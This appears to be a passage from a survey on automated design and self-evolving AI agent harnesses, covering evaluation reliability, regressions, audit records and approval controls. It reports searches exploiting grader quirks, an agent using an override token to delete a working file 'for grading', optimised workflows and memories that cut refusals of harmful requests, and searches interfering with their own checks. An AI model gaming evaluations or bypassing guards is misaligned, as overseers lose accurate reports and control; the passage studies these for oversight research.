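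Other studies found less variation. *RRSI* (2026) repeated each search once, and one pair of the resulting agents averaged 43.6 and 43.7 on tasks unlike those used in the search. In *M⋆* (2026), which evolves the part of the harness that manages memory, 14 of 15 searches beat the strongest baseline. But on LoCoMo, one of its three benchmarks, the average lead was 0.048 and the standard deviation between searches was 0.042. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) improved an agent for simulated smartphone tasks from 53.0% to 62.0%, and a second search reached 58.6%. Two searches can give similar results by chance, so the *MetaShare* (2026) protocol of five complete searches per setting is more informative.

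These results suggest that a search that beats its starting agent once will often do so again, but that the ranking of two search methods is much less reliable. They don't show whether whole-design search is less predictable than local editing. All seven methods in the largest study revise prompts, skills, memory or an existing harness, and none writes a complete new agent at every step. There is less evidence on whole-design search, mainly the uneven scores El and colleagues got from three runs of Meta Agent Search.

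Some gains are too large to be luck but still don't carry over. Zeng and colleagues looked for the single-sentence instruction most responsible for each large gain and added only that to the original agent. Across 27 model-benchmark pairs, this recovered a median of 90% of the reported gain. The instruction typically exploited a quirk of the evaluation, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. When they repaired the evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. New test tasks marked by the same grader wouldn't have exposed this problem.

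Zeng and colleagues conclude that searches already produce useful changes but can't identify them. They had a model write 100 skills (short instruction files) for command-line tasks. Choosing the best skill for each task appeared to raise success from 49.2% to 61.8%, but 100 equally good skills would have shown all but 3.4 points of that rise by chance. In another pool of 100 skills, the selection rules they tested, including GEPA's, picked the better of two skills 45% to 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. However, the rules had only one or two runs per skill to go on, and many of the pairs may have been almost equally good. More runs per candidate would probably help, but the same budget would then cover fewer candidates.

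### Equal averages and different failures

Even a reliable average score doesn't show which tasks the new version handles. Suppose a search replaces the original trip planner with the three-planner design, and the team runs both on the same 100 requests.

| Kind of request | Requests | Old planner passes | New planner passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City weekend | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| Trip with closed museums | 40 | 28 | 26 |
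| Rail journey | 20 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70 |

The totals are equal, but at least ten requests that the old planner handled now fail. When both versions succeed on 70 out of 100 requests, there could be anywhere from 0 to 30 regressions. The team has to compare the versions request by request, using more than one run of each. If every request has a 70% chance of success, running the same planner twice will produce about 21 apparent regressions.

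Tests of individual steps can help locate a failure. For the original planner, a developer could give the checking step a draft with a museum visit on a Monday and confirm that it reports the problem. Another test could give the writing step a list of prices and confirm that it uses them. After someone adds the budget check, the test of the writing step still works, and the test of the checking step needs only one more input. After a search replaces the system with three planners and a vote, there is no checking step to test. The old requests still work as tests of the whole system, but the team has to write new tests for its parts.

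The system in *HarnessX* (2026) is designed to keep the boundaries between components stable while a model rewrites the agent. Each component attaches to one of eight fixed points in the agent's loop, such as just before a tool call, and has to return the same type of data it received, so a model can replace one component without rewriting the others. Every edit also comes with a list of the tasks it should fix or might break, which can be checked against the results of the next run. Matching data types ensures that the components fit together, but not that the agent still behaves well, because a component can return the right type of data with the wrong content.

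### Small edits with wide effects

A local edit leaves most of the old tests valid, but those tests can still miss its effects. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic tried to make a new model less wordy by adding an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests had shown no regressions. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop on two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

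Two other changes from the preceding weeks made the problem harder to diagnose. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. The other was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug cleared it on every later turn. The bug got past code reviews, unit tests and tests of the whole product. The three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. All three were small, and their effects were hard to predict from their size.

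Anthropic could at least trace the prompt change and undo it, because the edit was small and the old prompt was still available. It now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to this prompt, and gradually releases changes that might make the agent less capable.

Text edits may be riskier than code edits. Park and colleagues counted how often changes to their smartphone agent fixed failed tasks and how often they broke working ones. Changes to code or control logic fixed 55% and broke 8%, while changes to prompts, tool descriptions and reminders fixed 58% and broke 17%. The conditions weren't equal, though, because the search made the code changes first, so the agent had more working behaviour to lose by the time the text changes were made.

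The number of tasks a change affects probably matters more than the change's length. One version of AutoSaddler ran without its checks for general usefulness, so it had neither a held-out evaluation nor a step for reviewing each edit's effects. In that version, one edit added a tool for progress messages and redirected the agent to it whenever the agent tried to use the ordinary messaging tool. Most tasks involve sending messages, and the share of previously working tasks that failed rose from 8% to 22%. This version ended at 50.6%, below the 53.0% of the agent it started from. It fixed about as many failures as the full method but broke more of what already worked.

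### A rule against breaking solved tasks

The obvious safeguard is to reject any edit that breaks a solved task. *HarnessX* does this, counting a task as solved if either of the agent's two attempts succeeds. The rule doesn't require an explanation of why an edit works, and it applies even when a model rates its own edit highly.

The rule failed on a set of telecom customer-service tasks. In five consecutive rounds, the search accepted an edit that added another reminder to the agent's instructions. The success rate rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as later reminders began to conflict with earlier ones. A model that reviews proposed edits flagged that all five were the same type, but it approved a sixth because the earlier predictions had mostly come true. The sixth reminder cut the success rate to 80.7%. The search recovered within two rounds by replacing the reminders with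 a structural change.

*HarnessX* attributes the missed drop to the two-attempt test, which records only whether a task passes and not how close it came to failing. Suppose the reminders lower an agent's chance of success on one task from 90% to 60% per attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts falls only from 99% to 84%, so the test will usually miss the change. But this can't be the whole explanation. A 14-point drop means many tasks went from solved to failed, and a full rerun before the search accepted the edit should have caught some of them.

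A stricter version of the rule, requiring every solved task to pass again, would reject most harmless edits. If each of 100 solved tasks has an independent 99% chance of passing again after such an edit, all 100 will pass only 37% of the time. A team can avoid this by allowing a few failures, but small losses can then accumulate over successive edits.

They seem to have accumulated on GAIA as well. An agent running on GPT-5.4 started at 73.8%, never exceeded that score, and ended at 49.5% after 15 rounds under the same rule. The agent uses live web tools, which may have worked less well in some rounds, but that alone probably doesn't explain a 24-point fall. In a second experiment, the search kept several versions of the agent and sent each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks. It ended at 87.4%, its highest score. In this setup, each edit only had to avoid breaking the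 tasks assigned to its own version.

*HarnessX* measures all of these scores on the tasks that guided the search, and its headline results mostly use the best round, so the selection effect described above may inflate them. The several-version result still needs a test on new tasks. The telecom failure is better evidence, because a lucky best round can't explain a collapse. Each step leading to it was small, local and tested, but adding up the steps' separate effects could not have predicted their combined effect.

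### When a change is safe to accept

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, drop the ban on edits that break tasks the agent already handles. They allow an edit to change performance on those tasks if its gains on failed tasks outweigh the largest loss those changes could cause.

Let $Z$ be the agent's failure rate. Let $L$ be the part of the change in the overall score that comes from failed tasks, and $D$ the average size of the change on tasks the agent already handles, counting gains and losses alike. A task that fails in three runs out of ten counts 30% as failed and 70% as handled. The overall change is $L$ plus $(1-Z)$ times the average change on handled tasks. In the worst case every change on those tasks is a loss, so

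$$\text{overall gain} \ge L - (1-Z)\,D.$$

Suppose the trip planner fails 30% of its requests, and an edit raises its success on those by 20 points. Then $L$ is $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. If results on the other requests change by 5 points on average, those changes can lower overall success by at most $0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.035$, so the edit gains at least 2.5 points overall. If they change by 10 points on average, the possible loss is 7 points, so an overall gain is no longer guaranteed, though the edit may still help.

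A team can only estimate these quantities, so Cai and colleagues' acceptance rule allows for error in each. It sets a minimum for $L$ and a maximum for $D$, and accepts an edit only if the guaranteed gain is still positive after allowing for those errors. With thresholds of 0.06 and 0.05, an error of 1 point in $L$ and 2 points in $D$ would reduce the guaranteed gain from 2.5 points to 0.1, since $0.06 - 0.01 - 0.7 \times 0.07 = 0.001$.

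Getting the errors that low requires running each task many times. If two identical agents each succeed at a task half the time and a developer runs it once on each, the results will differ half the time, so $D$ appears to be 50 points when nothing has changed. Under the bound that Cai and colleagues use, it takes about 4,600 runs of a task to estimate one agent's success rate on it to within 2 points with 95% confidence. The bound is conservative, but even a tenth of that number would be impractical for most of the searches covered so far.

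The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The model, the grader and the mix of tasks that users bring stay the same. If a better rail planner attracts more rail travellers, the guarantee needs a correction.
- The tasks used to test an edit are separate from the failures that inspired it.
- After each accepted edit, the team collects new test data. The old data helped to choose the new version, and its labels show what the previous version could do.

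If each step uses fresh data, the guaranteed gains add up over a series of edits. No rule that reuses the same tasks can guarantee this. But the guarantee covers only the average. If rail journeys make up a tenth of the planner's requests, an average change of 5 points could mean a 50-point loss on all of them. A team that cares about rail travellers needs to set a separate limit for them. The theory also covers only what the score measures, so an agent could become less likely to refuse harmful requests without breaking the rule.

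The theory gives a partial answer to how many candidates to test. If each attempt has probability $P$ of producing an edit that meets the targets, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent attempts does so is

$$1-(1-P)^N.$$

With $P$ at 10%, ten candidates give a 65% chance of at least one good edit, and 30 give 96%, as in the random-search example. Beyond that, more candidates add little unless good edits are much rarer. But the error margins have to hold for every candidate at once. With a standard correction for multiple tests, 30 candidates each need about twice as many test tasks as a single candidate would for the same margin. A team with a fixed budget may do better to test fewer candidates more thoroughly, especially if its current tests can barely distinguish them.

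The rule also stops approving improvements near a perfect score, because no possible gain is large enough to cover the changes it allows on handled tasks. With a limit of 5 points on those changes, it can't approve any further improvement once the agent succeeds about 95% of the time, even with perfect measurements. Cai and colleagues propose a second rule that counts only the losses an edit is shown to cause, and it can approve improvements past that point. But the remaining gains shrink as the agent improves, and in the worst case the minimum testing needed to confirm one doubles each time the remaining gap to a perfect score halves.

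A trial on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science code, shows that this caution can lead to good edits being rejected. Cai and colleagues had a model produce 288 edits to a coding agent, using three methods. The original validation, on 48 tasks, approved two. Later tests, with three runs per task, suggested that between 26% and 39% of the edits met the targets, though the uncertainty was large. One rejected edit had an estimated gain of 14.6 points on failed tasks, well above the required 5, but 48 tasks were too few to confirm it, and the lower end of its margin was only 3.8. Further runs supported a gain above 5 points.

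The theory does not depend on how much code an edit changes. A complete rewrite can pass if it doesn't change results on tasks the agent already handles, even though a one-line edit about answer length can fail. A complete rewrite will often change more of the agent's results, so it will usually need a larger gain on failed tasks to pass, but only testing can show whether this holds for a particular rewrite.

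## What a reviewer can learn from a generated design and its history

A test score can't explain why the trip planner sent someone to a closed museum, or whether last week's update caused it. To find out, a reviewer has to audit the system, which here means answering three questions:

- What does this version do?
- What changed from the last version?
- Why did the search keep the change?

A reviewer can easily answer these questions for the planner with the reworded checker prompt. It still writes a draft and checks it, one instruction changed, and the developer kept the new wording because it fixed four requests and broke two. For the design with three planners and a vote, the reviewer has to read a new program to find out what it does. Almost everything changed, and the only reason available for keeping the design may be its higher score.

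### Whether readable code is enough

Hu and colleagues expect automated design to make agents safer "through greater controllability and auditability", because the search produces explicit workflows that people can read. In their own experiments, they still ran all generated code in isolated containers and inspected it by hand for harmful behaviour, and they put warnings in the code they published. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* argues the opposite, that such systems are "difficult to audit or control prior to deployment" when an automated loop produces them, but neither paper tests its claim.

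An agent's code may be readable without showing how the model calls inside it will behave. A programmer who reads the best ARC agent's code can discover that it jumbles the reviewers' comments. But the code of the three-planner design shows only that each planner reads three plans and returns a vote. If the planners tend to vote for the longest plan, a programmer will find that out only by running the system on many requests.

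An experiment with agents that write their own tools suggests that reading a tool's code reveals only some of the faults. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and the agent could write a tool for it. The second carried a hidden risk, such as an archive with a file path that reaches into system folders. According to a model that judged the runs, the agents acted unsafely on the second task in 65.5% of cases on average. In about 35% of cases, the tool had a security flaw that a careful reader could have found. In another 31%, the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely, for example by skipping a check, and reading the tool's code wouldn't have revealed the problem.

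The amount of code is also a problem. Hu and colleagues had 25 or 30 programs per search to inspect, but Seyoum and Mittur's search produced 958 versions. A team could save time by reading only the winning version if the others never leave the sandbox. It can't safely rely on the names instead of reading the code, because the meta agent's labels are unreliable. Hu and colleagues renamed one of their three best ARC agents by hand because its generated name was confusing.

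A team might have a model read the code instead. Shao and colleagues tried something similar with outside code. They hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects and asked agents to turn each one into a tool. The agents had the full source, but even the best of six models refused only 7.3% of the 371 samples. The same model refused 69.0% when the instructions told it to assess the project's safety first, so it could evidently spot many of the attacks when told to look. The refusal rate on clean projects matters too, since a model that rejects everything would score perfectly on this test.

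### A harmless-looking workflow that refused less

Shao and colleagues also tested whether improving a workflow for ordinary coding could make it less safe. They used AFlow, which revises earlier workflows, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The search started from a single step that writes an answer and ran for 20 iterations on HumanEval tasks. They then took the workflow with the best HumanEval test score and gave it requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark.

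| | Original workflow | After 20 iterations | With an added safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The final workflow attempts the task three times independently, and an "ensemble" step then chooses among the attempts. It looks harmless, and it closely resembles the workflows that AFlow often produced in the tests by Jwalapuram and colleagues.

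Shao and colleagues attribute the drop to the ensemble step's tendency to select more detailed answers. In their example, one attempt only printed messages to simulate contact with an attacker's server, while another included working code for it. The ensemble step selected the working code. On an ordinary coding task, the same tendency would probably raise the score.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. If the model refused on each attempt 36.3% of the time and the attempts were independent, it would refuse on all three $0.363^3 = 4.8\%$ of the time. A step that always selects an answer when there is one would then produce a refusal rate close to the measured 5.6%. But Shao and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0.1, so three attempts at the same request should usually give the same result, and the true effect of choosing among them is probably smaller. The search may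 also have changed the prompts in a way that discouraged refusals. Running just one of the three attempts would show how much each explanation contributes.

The experiment covers one optimised workflow on one model, which already complied with most of the harmful requests before the search. Still, it shows that revising existing workflows through search can also make a system less safe. A reviewer could have answered all three audit questions correctly: the workflow makes three attempts and picks one, the search added the extra attempts and the selection step, and it kept them because the coding score rose. Those answers would not have revealed the drop in refusals. The reviewer also needs a test of refusals, which the search did not require.

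Adding text to an agent's memory can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues had the coding agent SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when those strategies were in its prompt. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have found only added notes from software repairs. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

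Run records can help explain such a change afterwards. In a simulation of customer service, Shao and colleagues gave an agent ten test queries after every ten rounds of conversation. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings. This explanation is plausible, and deleting that one memory and repeating the test would be a good way to check it.

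### What each kind of search leaves behind

The methods covered so far leave different records for a reviewer.

| | Local edit | Whole-design search | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main record | The difference from the parent | A stated idea, a program and a score | A written plan of changes |
| What does this version do? | What the parent did, apart from the edit's effects | The reviewer reads the whole program | The reviewer reads every role and step |
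| What changed? | The exact lines | There may be no single parent to compare with | The plan lists the intended changes |
| Why did the search keep it? | The scores before and after | The score | The score, since the plan only explains why the search tried the change |

Meta Agent Search stores every program, so a reviewer can compare any two designs. But its archive doesn't record which earlier designs the meta agent drew on. Hu and colleagues had to study the search's progress to find out where the best ARC agent's feedback mechanism came from. That is reasonable for one agent in a paper, but repeating it for every new version of a product would be a lot of work.

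SwarmAgentic's plans are more informative. In the trip-planner example, a reviewer could learn that the search added a price-checking role after a trip went over budget. But a particle moves to its new position even if its score falls, so a reviewer can't tell from the plan why a change survived.

A local edit has the clearest record of what changed, but the only recorded reason for the edit may be a higher score. If a model writes an explanation, it usually does so before the test, and the explanation may be wrong about what the edit will do.

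### Edits that come with predictions

In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the meta agent must list the tasks it predicts each edit will fix and the tasks the edit might break. The next round of tests shows whether the predictions were right.

The method starts with a coding agent that has only a shell tool. The harness keeps seven kinds of component in separate files, including the system prompt, the tools, the long-term memory and the "middleware", which is code that runs between the agent's steps. Each round works like this:

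1. **Run the agent.** It attempts each of the 89 TerminalBench-2 tasks twice.
2. **Check the last predictions.** The program compares them with the new results and undoes edits whose predicted fixes didn't appear.
3. **Diagnose failures.** A second agent reads the run records and writes a report on each task, plus an overview.
4. **Edit the harness.** The meta agent changes the files and writes an entry for each edit in a "change manifest". The entry covers the failure, its likely cause, the fix, the predictions and the reason for choosing that component.
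5. **Save the changes.** Each edit gets its own commit in Git, so a reviewer can see exactly which lines it changed.

For the trip planner, an entry might record that five plans went over budget because the checker added up prices incorrectly. The edit calculates the total in code. The meta agent predicts that this will fix requests 12, 31 and 40 but might break request 7, where the traveller gave no budget.

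A reviewer can use this record to trace an odd restriction in the shell tool back to the failures that led to it. In an image-rendering task, the agent produced a correct file, then deleted it while tidying up. For iteration 5, the meta agent added a written rule against this and a guard in the shell tool that blocks deletion of files that have passed a final check. The agent could still override the guard with a special token, and in iteration 7 it did so to delete a working web page, on the grounds that this left "a clean repo for grading". For iteration 8, the meta agent removed the override for such deletions.

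The predictions don't always separate the effects of different edits. The written rule and the guard shipped together, each with a prediction of the same four fixes, so both predictions came true when the image task began to pass. The run records help here because they show the guard blocking the deletion.

Lin and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the meta agent's predictions over nine rounds. Precision is the share of predictions that came true, and recall is the share of actual fixes or regressions that the meta agent predicted. The figures in brackets are for random predictions.

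| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it expected to fix | 33.7% (6.5%) | 51.4% (10.6%) |
| Tasks it expected to break | 11.8% (5.6%) | 11.1% (5.4%) |

The meta agent predicted about half of the fixes but few of the regressions. It named 43 tasks as at risk, of which five broke, and another 40 broke without warning. Some of those failures were probably due to chance, because two attempts per task are too few to separate a real regression from noise. Even so, an empty list of risks doesn't show a reviewer that an edit is safe.

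The best version succeeded in 137 of 178 attempts on TerminalBench-2 (77.0%), compared with 124 (69.7%) for the starting agent and a score of 71.9% for OpenAI's Codex. The 77.0% is probably too high, because it comes from a single search and Lin and colleagues measured it on the same 89 tasks that guided the edits. On SWE-bench Verified, which the search hadn't used, the score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, although the agent used 12% fewer tokens. The new harness also improved the scores of five other models or reasoning settings by 2.3 to 10.1 points, but these gains were also measured on TerminalBench-2.

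Even with a good record of each edit, a reviewer may misjudge the whole system. When Lin and colleagues added each of the final version's components to the starting agent separately, long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points, the tools by 3.3 and the middleware by 2.2, while the system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full system gained only 7.3. On the hardest tasks, the starting agent with only the new memory scored 63.3%, ten points above the full version. Lin and colleagues think that several components trigger the same final checks, which wastes turns on long tasks. A reviewer could miss this overlap in the manifest because each component could look sensible in its own entry.

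The manifest also covers only what the benchmark tests. If the trip planner became more likely to reveal other customers' bookings, no prediction would fail unless the tests included requests for that information. A team could add harmful requests to the task set and count a regression whenever the agent stops refusing one it used to refuse. The next round would then measure the loss even if the meta agent had not foreseen it. Lin and colleagues describe the method as a research prototype without a complete set of safeguards.

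### A document that explains the design

Song, Yue and Pang (2026) argue in *ABSTRAL* that code isn't enough to explain a design, because it doesn't record why an arrangement of agents suits a task. Their method keeps those reasons in a document called SKILL.md and builds the system from it. The document has four sections, shown here with examples from their tests on banking tasks.

| Section | Example |
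|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Verify who owns an account before changing its balance |
| Reasons for the structure | Use agents in parallel when parts of a task are independent |
| Specialist roles | An agent that handles credit applications |
| Instructions for building the system | The format of messages between agents |

In each iteration, a meta agent reads the document and builds a complete team of agents. After the team attempts 20 tasks, the meta agent compares failed runs with successful ones, sorts the failures by type, and edits the section responsible. For example, if an agent had the right information but reached the wrong conclusion, the meta agent adds a rule to the domain knowledge.

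Each specialist role also has a reference to the run that prompted it, so a reviewer can look up the failure that led to the role. The credit-application agent, for example, appeared after a more general agent failed on requests that required verifying income, looking up a credit score and calculating a limit in the right order. The version of the document behind the best team had 71 rules in 1,766 words, which a person could read in about ten minutes.

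That team, running on GPT-4o, passed 14 of 20 validation tasks (70%) and 62 of 94 test tasks (66.0%). A single GPT-4o agent in the same software passed 50% of the 40 validation tasks, and the published figure for GPT-4o is 59.0%. Neither baseline was measured on the same 94 test tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A second search peaked at 65% on validation. The correct outcome in all 94 test tasks was to complete the customer's request, so the test doesn't measure whether the team refuses requests it should refuse.

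Song and colleagues call the document a "human-readable audit trail", but they didn't test whether people could use it to find faults or predict what the system would do. It explains the design better than it describes the system's behaviour. For example, the document gives a reason for running specialists in parallel, but a reviewer would need the run records to learn that only about a quarter of the team's turns produced a tool call and about two thirds of tasks hit the 20-turn limit.

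Every five iterations, the meta agent merges similar rules in the document and removes those with fewer than three supporting runs. In one case this reduced 75 rules to 55. The shorter document is easier to read, but the meta agent might remove a rule about a rare and serious failure because only one run supports it. A reviewer therefore needs the old versions of the document as well as the latest one.

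### When the whole design is new

ABSTRAL offers some evidence on whether a record can survive a complete redesign. After eight iterations, it starts again with a structure that must differ from earlier ones by a minimum amount. It keeps the domain knowledge but clears the specialist roles. This is reasonable because a rule about account ownership applies to any team of agents, while a role may only make sense in the team it came from.

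The first structure, a manager directing four specialists, passed 35% of tasks in its first iteration. The second, which sent work to specialists in parallel, passed 50% in its first. Song and colleagues attribute the higher starting score to the knowledge carried over, but the structure changed at the same time, and the difference is only three tasks out of 20. Running the second structure with an empty document would show how much the old rules helped. Keeping the rules preserves what was learned about banking during the search, but a reviewer can't tell from them which old behaviours the new team has lost.

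Predictions could also work for a new design, as long as the tasks stay the same. Before testing the three-planner system, the meta agent could list the requests it expects to fix and those it might break. But a correct prediction wouldn't show which part of the new program was responsible, and after an incorrect one the team could do little except return to the old planner or investigate the whole design. The meta agent foresaw only about one regression in nine when editing individual components, so it would probably do no better with a complete rewrite. This would be easy to test with Meta Agent Search, which already runs each new design on the same validation questions. The test would only require adding a request for predictions to the prompt and storing the result for every question in the archive.

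## Who approves a system that keeps being replaced

Suppose a manager at a travel company approved the original trip planner last month. She read both prompts, ran 100 requests and confirmed that the planner couldn't book anything without the customer's consent. Since then, a search has replaced the planner four times, and nobody has decided whether her approval still applies.

The argument that replacement undermines oversight has three premises:

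1. Approval rests on evidence about one version.
2. A new design inherits little of that evidence.
3. People review designs more slowly than a search produces them.

If all three are true, either reviewers spend less time on each version or the search has to wait for them.

### How far the premises hold

The manager's test results describe only the version she tested, but her approval also rested on limits outside the planner. If the booking system rejects any payment that the customer hasn't confirmed, it will do so for every planner the search writes. So the first premise holds for evidence about how the planner behaves, but not for evidence about what those limits allow it to do.

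When a new design replaces an old one, the manager can still test it on the old requests, but loses the tests of individual steps and whatever they learned from reading the old prompts. A local edit preserves more of this evidence, though it can affect more of the system than it appears to, as with Claude Code's word limit.

Safety tests can also become outdated when the method for producing updates changes, because they may not cover what the new method produces (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*). For example, a company has little reason to test whether the planner deletes files if its search can only reword prompts, but the company needs that test once the search can write code.

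Reviewers can sometimes keep up with a search. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce 80 agents on SWE-bench, or roughly six a day, which a small team could read. A search over prompts for a task that takes little compute can produce hundreds in that time. But most candidates never reach a user, so review only needs to keep pace with the new versions that go live.

### Reviewer hours before release and during use

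Suppose reviewing a local edit takes one hour, reviewing a new design takes six, and a reviewer can do six hours of careful reading a day. The table compares a search that finishes before release with one that keeps replacing the live system.

| | Local edits | Whole designs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sandboxed candidates, one released | At most 6 hours in total | 6 hours in total |
| The same search, with every candidate reviewed | 1,000 hours in total | 6,000 hours in total |
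| Ten live replacements a day | 10 hours a day | 60 hours a day |
| Reviewers needed for the live replacements | 2 | 10 |

Local edits made before release may save no review time. If the winning design is 40 edits away from the version in use, reading every edit takes 40 hours, while reading the final design as a new program takes six. Local edits save time mainly when each one goes live separately.

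The company could also collect the day's ten replacements and review only the last, which takes six hours even for a whole design. If the planner handles 200 requests a day and the new version would raise its success rate from 70% to 74%, each day of waiting means eight fewer acceptable plans. A travel company can accept that loss, so making the search wait is often a reasonable answer to the argument. Waiting is harder to justify when the new version fixes a dangerous fault, although going back to an older version may be quicker than reviewing a new one.

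If a search keeps one candidate out of 1,000, only that one needs approval for use, but the search still has to run all 1,000 to score them, and any of them could do damage during a test. Suppose each candidate has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful that the sandbox fails to contain. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the 1,000 does so is 63%. Someone therefore has to approve the sandbox, including its network access and any real data in it, before the search starts.

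Reviewing each version is impractical when a system chooses a design for every request, as MaAS and EvoFSM do. At 200 requests a day, reading every design would take up to 1,200 hours a day.

### Approving the process and its limits

People can approve the search instead of each result. The manager could let the search change prompts and steps but not permissions. She could also require every new version to pass a fixed set of tests and limit it to 5% of requests in its first week. Any version that meets those conditions would then go live without her approval.

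*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes permission to act, such as making a booking, from permission "to become", which covers the internal changes an agent may undergo, how quickly, and under what review. Most companies have rules only for the first. Tallam also recommends comparing an agent with a baseline over time, because small changes that each look reasonable can add up to behaviour nobody approved, as with the telecom agent's reminders.

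Approving a process works only if its tests measure what people care about. A search that keeps the highest scorer may favour unsafe designs without anyone intending it. Gong and colleagues propose measuring this directly. If $r_k$ is the risk of candidate $k$, $q_k$ its share of the proposals and $p_k$ its share after selection, the shift in risk due to selection is

$$\Delta = \sum_k p_k r_k - \sum_k q_k r_k.$$

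Suppose three new planners reveal another customer's booking in 0%, 1% and 5% of test conversations, an average of 2%. If the search keeps the third because it scores best, the shift is 5% minus 2%, or 3 percentage points. One result could easily be a coincidence, but a positive average over 50 rounds would suggest that planners that leak more tend to score higher. To calculate the shift, the company has to keep the rejected planners and test them for leaks too, which most searches don't do.

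Spot checks can help too. Suppose the search puts 200 versions live in a month and the manager reads ten of them. If a fifth of all versions have a fault she would recognise, she has an 89% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 20 does, the chance falls to 40%. Spot checks can therefore show her that a process often goes wrong, but she learns very little from them about a version she hasn't read.

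Even a change that stays within an approved plan can cause problems in other systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses those ratings to set its alarm thresholds after surgery. An update recalibrates the first system, as its plan allows. The second may then miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it. Whoever approves the process has to know which other systems use the updated system's output.

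Approving the process seems a good answer for systems that do little damage when they fail, such as a planner that can't spend money. For anything more dangerous, this approach would need much better tests than most of the searches covered here use.

### Four controls

Gong and colleagues propose four controls for systems that keep changing. They don't test the controls, so the case for each one rests on reasoning about how it would work.

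The company decides which parts of the system the search can change and who can add to that list. An agent might be allowed to propose new skills, for example, but not to alter the security tests or give itself more permissions. A mechanism outside the restricted parts has to enforce these limits.

Each candidate runs in a sandbox, or alongside the live system without affecting users, until its test results are available. Passing the tests gives the approver evidence but does not itself authorise the release.

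Whoever proposes a version shouldn't be able to approve it, because searches have sometimes raised their scores by interfering with the check instead of improving the system. A second model can act as the checker, but it may share the blind spots of the model that proposed the version. If an update would change the tests or the approval procedure, someone the update can't replace has to decide whether to approve it.

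For each version of the system, the company records where it came from, the test evidence, who approved it, any change in permissions, and what now depends on it. If a version turns out to be unsafe, the company can use these records to find later versions that may have inherited the problem.

The controls differ in how much they rely on small steps.

| Control | Works equally well for whole designs | Relies on small steps |
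|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Limits on spending, data and network access | Protecting one step while others change |
| Tests | Requests run through the whole system | Tests of a single step |
| Separate approver | The power to refuse a release | Approval after reading a few changed lines |
| Lineage and recovery | Going back to a complete old version | Undoing one edit and keeping later ones |

A search over whole designs can therefore use all four controls, but it has to rely more on limits outside the program and on tests of the finished system. Logged predictions also help most when the steps are small. Gong and colleagues want stronger checks for changes to shared components or the update procedure than for isolated local changes, which is sensible as long as "local" refers to a change's effects.

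### What a rollback leaves behind

Going back to an old version may be less safe than it sounds, because the agent may have saved notes in the meantime. Tallam tested what happens when someone restores an agent's instructions but not its memory.

The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, with instructions to reason carefully and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced these with instructions to be concise and decisive. The agent then interacted with simulated users who preferred quick, confident answers, and could save those interactions to memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original instructions and kept the memory.

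GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the new, decisive style on five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The average was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 after the edit and the saved memories, and 5.4 after the instructions went back. The share of the change that remained was

$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0} = 0.68.$$

About two thirds of the change survived the rollback, though with five tasks and one model as judge, the exact figure means little. It is unclear how much of the effect came from the edit, because the users' preferences could also have made an agent with the original instructions more decisive, and Tallam didn't run that comparison. But a team that restores a prompt and forgets to restore the memory would face the same problem, whatever its cause.

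A follow-up pilot used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and replaced the judge with a numerical measure of how far the answers were in meaning from the original agent's. After the rollback, that distance was still about 80% of its earlier value. But the "memory" was a fixed list of 50 technical questions and answers that didn't depend on the edit. The restored agent differed from the original only in having that list in its context, and the list alone could have changed its answers. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't show whether memory carried the change forward, and plans a larger study that also clears the memory.

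The trip planner would have this problem after a whole redesign as well as after a prompt edit. If the three-planner version saved notes about customers for a month before the company switched back, the old planner would be using notes it was never tested on. The company could restore the memory from the same date as the code, but it would lose a month of useful information, such as a customer's allergy. Noticing a bad version sooner would reduce this loss, which is another reason slow review is risky when a search runs during use.

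### Whether a successor inherits permissions

Suppose the planner may now spend up to 10,000 euros a day on bookings. If every new version starts with a fresh limit, ten replacements in one day raise the possible total to 110,000 euros, because the original and each of its ten successors could spend the full amount without exceeding its own limit.

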